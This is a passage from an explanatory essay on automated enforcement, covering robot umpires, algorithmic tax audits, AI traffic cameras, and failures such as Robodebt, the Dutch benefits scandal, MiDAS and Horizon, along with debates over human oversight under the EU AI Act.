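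Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is best understood as the rule itself, not an approximation of it. They compare it with speed cameras, many of which issue fines only to drivers going several miles per hour over the posted limit. This describes well what players and drivers experience, but it goes too far if it means that the machine cannot be wrong, since a badly aligned camera would still misapply the 53.5% limit. More accurately, MLB made a new rule, partly to suit the machine, and then had the machine apply it. A company that automates its expenses policy will probably also rewrite the policy, partly to suit the software, and its staff should see the new version.

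### Umpires whose calls players can challenge

MLB introduced challenges in the 2026 season. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask for the machine's ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026, including the first months of the new system.

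Players made 8,447 challenges, about four per game, and 53.6% succeeded. Players challenge the calls that look wrong to them, so this rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall. Wang and colleagues cite a website that put individual umpires' accuracy between 91% and 96% in 2025. Similarly, an office that loses half its appeals may still decide most cases correctly.

Umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's strike zone in 2026. When a standard fastball passed up to three inches outside the zone, they called it a strike 41.9% of the time from 2015 to 2025 and 25.0% of the time in 2026. Their error rate on pitches just inside the zone hardly changed, at about 15%. Umpires had raised their threshold for calling a strike, and they had also become better at telling balls from strikes near the edge, though no more than the trend of earlier seasons would have predicted.

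Part of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of benchmark. Measuring 2018 calls against the zone MLB adopted in 2026 counts some calls as errors that were correct under the rule at the time. Lee and colleagues adjusted their estimates of the boundary for differences between the official zones. But because the new zone and the challenges arrived together for every umpire, they could not tell whether umpires were responding to the threat of correction or learning a new rule. The league could separate the two by using the new zone in all of its minor-league games and allowing challenges in a random half of them.

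When the machine changed an individual call from a ball to a strike, the umpire was more willing to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect this effect at the start of the umpire's next game, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting one. The favourable treatment of star batters also shrank in 2026. Umpires may overreact to a mistake they have just made in public, so a change after a correction is not necessarily an improvement.

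Players left many wrong calls unchallenged. When umpires misjudged a pitch by one to three inches, batters challenged about 19% to 30% of the mistakes that hurt their side, while the fielding side challenged about 31% to 65% of those that hurt theirs. These figures include only cases in which the team had a challenge left.

Saving challenges for later explains little of this, since teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two. Players seem to have been unsure that the call was wrong, because they cannot see a pitch's exact position. They challenged more often when the information they had suggested they would win. People outside sport often have even less information. A customer whose bank blocks a payment may not know which rule she supposedly broke, so a right of appeal will leave many mistakes uncorrected.

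### A league with no human calls

In 2024, South Korea's top baseball league began using a machine to call every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The umpire hears the call through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it. In *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, Cho and Lee (2026) examined 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026. Umpires' calls matched the machine's rule about 91.5% of the time in the two seasons before the change, compared with 98.6% for the machine's calls. The remaining 1.4% may not be mistakes, because Cho and Lee had to reconstruct parts of the rule. When they used the system's own list of players' heights, they matched 99.1% of its calls.

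As in America, the comparison is harsh on the umpires, who had not been asked to enforce the machine's zone. Better evidence that calls became more consistent comes from circumstances that should not affect a call. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each circumstance changed the chance of a strike on pitches near the edge of the zone, compared with similar pitches in other circumstances.

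| Circumstance | Human umpires | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Batter well ahead, with more balls than strikes | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Batter has two strikes against him | −6.7 | +0.2 |
| Star batter | −1.5 | −0.3 |

Umpires had been helping whichever side was in trouble. They were reluctant to call a strike that would put the batter out and more generous to a pitcher who was close to giving up a walk, though the rulebook provides for neither. The advantage for stars is less certain, since it became statistically insignificant under some other reasonable methods of analysis. Cho and Lee found no favouritism towards the home team for the machine to remove.

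Catchers skilled at framing lost the most obvious advantage. Under human umpires, a catcher who was good at getting strikes called in one half of a season's games was usually good at it in the other half. This pattern disappeared when the machine called pitches. A catcher one standard deviation above average had been worth about 4.5 runs a season through framing, which is small compared with a team's total runs.

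The new zone also helped some players and hurt others. Umpires had placed the top of the zone at nearly the same height for everyone, about 102 cm above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest. The machine scales the zone to the batter and puts the top at about 110 cm for the tallest group, so tall batters face more high strikes. Left-handed pitchers benefited when facing left-handed batters, because umpires had called unusually few strikes on the inside edge in those match-ups.

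These changes had little effect on results, because few pitches land where the machine and the umpires disagree. Even left-handed pitchers facing left-handed batters gained only about one extra strike in every 23 turns at bat. A batter's height had no detectable effect on whether he reached two strikes or three balls. If a compliance system changes many borderline decisions but borderline cases are rare, most people will hardly notice.

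Pitchers responded to the machine more than batters did. They threw more high pitches, which the machine was more likely to call strikes, though right-handed pitchers had already begun to do so. Batters showed no clear change in when they swung. Cho and Lee suggest this is because a pitcher can plan where to throw and use the same plan against every batter, while a batter has a fraction of a second to decide. Businesses that can plan around an automated inspector may likewise adapt faster than customers who encounter it only occasionally.

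The Korean and American machines use different strike zones. Since 2025, the top of the Korean zone has been 55.75% of a batter's height, compared with 53.5% in America. For a batter 183 cm tall, that is 102 cm instead of 98 cm, so a pitch between those heights could be a strike in Korea but a ball in America. Full automation also leaves no independent human call to use if the equipment stops working, as the line-calling system did at Wimbledon in 2025.

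### Choosing whom to audit in Senegal

A tax office can audit only some firms each year, so someone has to choose them. Unlike an umpire calling a pitch, whoever chooses must guess where the breaches are, because tax law defines what a firm owes but doesn't identify which firms are hiding something.

Senegal's tax administration let researchers compare two ways of choosing which firms to audit. Inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme using their own judgement, and an algorithm selected the other half by scoring firms for inconsistencies in their tax declarations and other records.

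*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits chosen by the algorithm uncovered 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The size of the evasion gap is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 89%. World Bank staff have since reproduced the revised results from the study's data and code (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*).

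Some of the undetected evasion may have been at firms whose audits never took place. The experiment therefore tested an algorithm together with inspectors who had to act on its choices, which is how most offices would use one. But resistance from inspectors is probably not the whole explanation. An earlier paper on the experiment, *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), found that inspectors chose larger firms, where a similar rate of evasion produces bigger fines. Bachas and colleagues also calculate that a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have raised the amount detected only moderately. As explanations, they point to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

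The algorithm did not reduce corruption either. It selected firms without self-interest, but this was not enough to keep the process honest, because an inspector still had to visit each firm and could take a bribe there.

*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another Senegalese study, had the opposite result. Algorithms valued property for tax more accurately and more evenly than officials did. The researchers attribute the officials' poorer performance to limited knowledge, not collusion with owners. The two studies may differ because a house is hard to hide, while a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records that the algorithm uses. Taxpayers who faced the same bill did not mind whether an algorithm had produced it. They seem to have cared about the amount, whereas many participants in the scenario experiments cared who enforced the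 rule.

### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

The Australian state of Victoria uses roadside cameras to catch drivers holding phones and people not wearing seatbelts properly. Image-recognition software scans a photograph of every passing vehicle and sends possible offences to people for review. The cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles from July 2023 to September 2025. The table shows the outcomes per 1,000 vehicles, based on *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) by the state's auditor, VAGO.

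| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI scan | 853 | 147 |
| Human review by the contractor | 140 | 7 |
| Decision by the police | 1 | 6 |

The AI flagged about 4.6 million vehicles, but the police issued only 188,493 fines, about 4% of that number. Unlike many participants in the laboratory experiments, the reviewers did much more than approve the AI's output.

The review procedure probably helps people catch the AI's mistakes. An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, first checks each flagged image, and a team leader confirms that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees then examine the image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides or refers it to the police. Reviewers may reject a photograph when they cannot tell whether the driver is holding a phone or another object, such as a wallet. They also see so many false flags that they have little reason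 to assume the AI is right. Most images that reach the police show genuine offences, which could make officers less critical, but the police still reject somewhere between 8% and 20% of them, allowing for rounding in the published figures.

These figures show how many cases each stage removed, but not whether the removals were correct. Some rejected photographs must have shown real offences that were too blurred to prove, and some fined drivers may have been innocent. The police have a reason to be careful, because drivers can contest a fine in court, where the police bear the cost and risk of the proceedings.

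The 853 vehicles that the AI cleared are harder to check because privacy rules require the authorities to delete their images within 24 hours unless they need them for monitoring. Victoria's justice department kept a sample of these photographs of people who had apparently done nothing wrong, so that it could test the AI's accuracy and find what it missed. VAGO found that the department had held some images longer than the law allows.

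Australian states can use such software differently. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that Queensland's system cut cases needing human review by 98%, compared with 85% in Victoria. If both states count in the same way, reviewers see about 20 vehicles in every thousand in Queensland and 147 in Victoria. Queensland's software may be better at recognising offences, or the state may have set a stricter threshold and be missing more of them. Queensland issued 114,000 fines in 2024, after checks by the supplier and then by the state revenue office. iTnews also reports that the Queensland Audit Office (2025) found gaps in how the state manages the system's ethical risks.

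Victoria's government does not know whether its cameras have made the roads safer, because the justice department collected no figures beforehand on crashes caused by phones or missing seatbelts. Road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but other causes could explain the rise, and it might have been larger without the cameras. The share of road users caught on camera breaking these rules fell from 0.69% to 0.47% over two years, but the share of people who admitted in surveys to using a phone while driving stayed at about 52%. Drivers may have learned where the cameras are, or the surveys may include phone use that the cameras would not count.

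### From boundary lines to laws

At his confirmation hearing, US Chief Justice John Roberts compared a judge to an umpire who calls balls and strikes. Wang and colleagues note that the comparison presents a judge as someone who neutrally applies ready-made rules. That is nearly true of some legal work. Whether someone has broken a speed limit, missed a filing deadline or exceeded a maximum fridge temperature depends on one measurable fact, much as a line call does. An organisation can expect a machine to make these decisions more consistent if its instruments work.

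Most cases depend on more than one fact. A seatbelt camera cannot detect a passenger's medical exemption, and a photograph of a phone doesn't prove who was holding it a second earlier. Sport has few excuses of this kind. A pitcher cannot argue that he missed the strike zone for a good reason, so a study of umpires cannot show how well a machine would handle a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. Where the law uses a standard, such as careful driving, no equivalent of the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye can determine the right answer.

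People in sport also get unusually quick and public feedback. An umpire learns within seconds that he was wrong, in front of thousands of people. A benefits officer may hear about a successful appeal months later, or never, so she can learn less from appeals and has less reason to fear them.

The tennis officials' reaction to an awkward correction is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on cameras or crowds. Suppose a benefits office lets claimants appeal against refusals, but nobody reviews approvals. An officer who wants to avoid being corrected will approve the doubtful claims. If the office added software that checked only approvals, she would have a reason to refuse them instead, even though the law and the claimants hadn't changed.

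## Documented failures and the legal response

Sports leagues record every call, but when automated enforcement goes badly wrong elsewhere, the facts often emerge only years later, when a court or public inquiry reconstructs them. In most of the cases below, the main safeguard was the accused person's ability to prove that the system was wrong.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a recipient earns in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt looked for overpayments using income figures from the tax office, which cover longer periods. As the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the system spread a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with the income she had reported. If the two did not match, it sent her a letter asking for an explanation.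 If she did not supply enough evidence by the deadline, it assumed that the average was right and demanded repayment of the difference.

Averaging is reliable only when income is steady. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100. The table shows how averaging affects three people over two fortnights.

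| Earnings in each fortnight | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600, $600 | $500 | $500 | None |
| $0, $200 | $950 | $1,000 | $50 in her favour |
| $0, $2,000 | $500 | $100 | False debt of $400 |

The error can be much larger when someone finds a job partway through the year. A student might spend 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings, then earn $26,000 in the remaining 13. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to $50 a fortnight instead of $500. If the system applied that average to the whole year, it would demand $5,850 from her even though she had reported her income correctly. Students were especially exposed to this error because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

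Deanna Amato claimed benefits while studying, shortly before she started work. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the benefits agency Centrelink averaged her income over the 2011–12 tax year and said she owed A$2,754, including a 10% penalty. It sent eight letters to an address she had left, and she learned of the debt only when it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank what she had actually earned, and the overpayment turned out to be A$1.48.

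The software worked as designed and applied the same method to everyone, but that method did not match the law, which required actual fortnightly income. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how the human checks had changed. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could require employers to supply records. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for records. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

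Even people who tried to correct the system could fail. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms D, had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She asked online for a review of her A$2,203.24 debt and said she learned by text message at 2 a.m. the next morning that the decision stood. When a specialist later used her payslips, the debt fell to A$332.21.

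Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the calculation of payments would not change. By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. He had examined whether the system calculated correctly from its data, but the more important question was whether it could lawfully treat an average as evidence. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that an Ombudsman's report on the scheme had been procured by deception involving the Department of Social Services.

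The judge Beach (2026) recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 did owe part or all of the money, even though the claims had no legal basis. The government promised to refund what it had collected, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay another A$112 million. Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which also covers people made ill by a death to which the deceased's Robodebt contributed.

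Robodebt is a debatable example of trusting a machine too much. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, and Beach called the decision to continue after 2017 "clearly disreputable". Officials had ample evidence against the output by the time of that decision. Continuing to use it fits the definition of overreliance, but training them about automation bias would hardly have helped.

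### False accusations in three other countries

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software helped the tax authorities choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials had to review the applications it flagged but could not see why an application had received a high score. NL Times reports that in many cases officials did not scrutinise the accusations adequately.

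False flags did so much damage because officials enforced the repayment rule harshly. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry, says that parents had to repay all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. A correct flag could therefore ruin a family too. A model that ignored citizenship would have spread the harm more evenly, but the rule would have been just as harsh.

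The number of victims is uncertain. By October 2024, the government had recognised 37,758 of the more than 69,000 people who had come forward, according to NL Times' *Almost 38,000 people affected by childcare benefits scandal recognized, fines increase* (2024). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many removals the scandal caused.

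From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud, which under state law required an intentional false statement or concealment. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes spreading quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It sent questionnaires to people whose figures did not match, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute.

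The state later reviewed these decisions. By August 2015, MiDAS had made 40,195 findings of fraud by itself, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The lower error rate in cases involving staff suggests that they caught some mistakes, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

The British Post Office's Horizon system was the accounting software used by the sub-postmasters who ran local branches. Their contracts made them liable for losses due to carelessness or error, and faults in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing when it was not. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself. The courts should have provided an independent check, but English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and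 sub-postmasters rarely had access to the records that could have provided it. One of them, Lee Castleton, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. He still lost a civil case over about £25,000 in 2007 and had to pay legal costs of £321,000.

In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. According to the public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, about 1,000 people were convicted, and at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

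### Recent cases involving AI

Many universities forbid students to submit AI-generated text as their own work, and some have used software that estimates how likely an essay is to be machine-written. Lecturers are meant to treat the score as a reason to look further. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said the figures were overstated but confirmed that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over notes and search histories to clear their names, and some waited months for a decision. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

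Even a low error rate produces many false accusations at this scale. When Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in 2023, it calculated that, with a 1% error rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers students had submitted the year before. The errors may also fall mostly on non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these speakers' English-test essays, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, so the gap may have too. Accused students also have a harder time disproving the accusation than Amato did, because no employer or bank has records of who wrote their work.

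In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte Australia reviewed the software behind a system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and it refunded part of the fee. The department had commissioned the report to check an automated system, but nobody had properly checked the language model's output. Deloitte's reviewers and the department should have caught the errors, which anyone could have found by looking up the references. Deloitte said the errors did not affect its recommendations, and no jobseeker is known to have lost money because of them.

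At Wimbledon that year, cameras and software replaced the line judges, and a recorded voice called "out" when a ball missed the court. During a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, an operator switched off part of the system by mistake, and it missed three calls. The umpire made two of them himself, although nobody had told him that the system was off. The third was on a shot by Kartal that landed clearly out, and the call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. The umpire stopped play and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point but won the match. The organisers then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking during a match.

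### What kinds of errors these were

| Case | Kind of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Wrongly specified rule | Average income stood in for actual income |
| Dutch benefits | Commission errors and a harsh rule | Officials acted on false flags and demanded full repayment |
| Michigan | Wrongly specified rule, then commission errors | Mismatches and silence counted as fraud, and staff approved some of the findings |
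| Horizon | Commission errors | Prosecutors treated false shortfalls as real losses |
| AI-text detectors | Commission errors | Staff accused students because of false flags |
| Deloitte report | Commission errors | Consultants accepted invented sources |
| Wimbledon | Omission error | The umpire did not call a ball out when the system was silent |

Only one of the seven cases is mainly about an omission error, but this probably reflects how failures come to light more than how often each kind occurs. A person facing a false accusation has a strong reason to complain. When a tax office misses a fraud because its software did not flag it, usually only the fraudster knows. The omission at Wimbledon became public because the players, the crowd and television viewers could see where the ball had landed.

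Most of these systems followed instructions that people had written rather than learning from data. They include Robodebt, Horizon and, largely, MiDAS. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". The Dutch risk model, the text detectors, the language model Deloitte used and Wimbledon's ball-tracking software come closer to what people now mean by AI.

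The older cases are still relevant because many of the mistakes concerned how people used the output. An agency that makes the accused disprove a machine's finding will harm people whenever the finding is wrong, whatever technology produced it. These cases are less useful for predicting what the errors will look like. Robodebt's flaw was easy to explain and to prove with a payslip, and it affected every case with uneven earnings. A language model's errors may be more scattered and harder to explain, so one successful appeal may not reveal what is wrong in other cases. A more capable model might have identified income averaging as unlawful, but the department's lawyers had already done so without changing the outcome.

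### Why failures do not give a failure rate

Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 1,339 reports covering 2015 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories. They used three language models to identify incidents in which people relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and counted an incident only if all three models labelled it that way. One of the researchers checked the labels. The number of such incidents rose as organisations adopted more AI, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

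These counts do not show whether people are becoming more careless. The number of reported failures depends on three things:

reported failures = uses of AI × failure rate × share of failures reported.

If use grows tenfold and reports only double, with no change in reporting habits, the failure rate has fallen by 80%. The share of incidents that involve overreliance is no better a measure, because it would also rise if other kinds of incidents became rarer. The database also gives a poor sense of scale. Robodebt is a single incident in it, filed under a title about false notices to "thousands" and supported by press reports such as The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019). One lawyer's brief with invented citations can also be a single incident.

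Glenn gives figures for five people who complained about Robodebt and whose debts the department reassessed. Their combined debt fell by 93%, from A$16,211 to A$1,210. People with correct debts have less reason to complain, so these cases don't show how much of the money Robodebt claimed overall was not owed.

A better-known figure, which critics called the scheme's error rate, was also misleading. It was the share of people sent a first letter, about 20%, who turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the mismatch. Glenn objected that the letters were only requests for an explanation, and that the share had been similar when staff did the work. But the figure didn't show that the remaining debts were correct either, because people who never replied, such as Amato, still ended up with debts. The department told Glenn that it had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low.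 He recommended testing a large sample that included people who had not responded. This would have produced a real error rate, like the one Michigan could report after reviewing its decisions.

### What European law requires

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a clear way for people to seek review. The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person supervising the system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally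 confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 would have covered few of the failures described here, even if they had all happened in the EU after those dates. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt or Horizon, and perhaps not MiDAS. The Dutch model would count as high-risk because it helped decide who kept a public benefit. The Act also lists systems that detect cheating during tests as high-risk, but it is unclear whether that includes software that checks essays written at home. The list does not include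 AI used in a consultant's report or a tennis match.

Where Article 14 does apply, awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Even the best-trained students in Skitka's cockpit experiment followed many of the aid's wrong instructions. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Whether required oversight makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that human oversight requirements can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. An agency can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that built it. Green would require agencies to justify using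 an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

Robodebt gives his argument some support. IDM reports that the Royal Commission's main message has been summarised as "There should have been a human in the loop". But between July 2015 and the launch of the automated system a year later, staff applied the same approach to 100,000 cases by hand. People who apply an unlawful formula also produce unlawful debts, though more slowly. Michigan's 44% error rate also supports this point.

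Oversight does sometimes work. The reviewers of Victoria's traffic cameras rejected most of the AI's flags, so Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee AI effectively. Gaube and colleagues try to specify when they can. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having somebody present is not enough. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise when they should act, and enough control to do so. Somebody must assign them the task and give them training, time and clear responsibilities.

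By these standards, Dutch officials lacked understanding because they could not see the reasons for a score. The lawyers who doubted Robodebt understood the problem but had no power to stop it. The Wimbledon umpire had the authority to call the ball out but did not know he needed to.

In this reply, Gaube and colleagues concede much of Green's point. They cite him when they acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They still consider a human overseer useful alongside other protections. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what, and when. Green wants evidence before an agency uses a system, while a list of conditions can become another form to fill in if nobody measures the result. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by requiring agencies to test their reviewers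 with planted errors before launch and publish the results.
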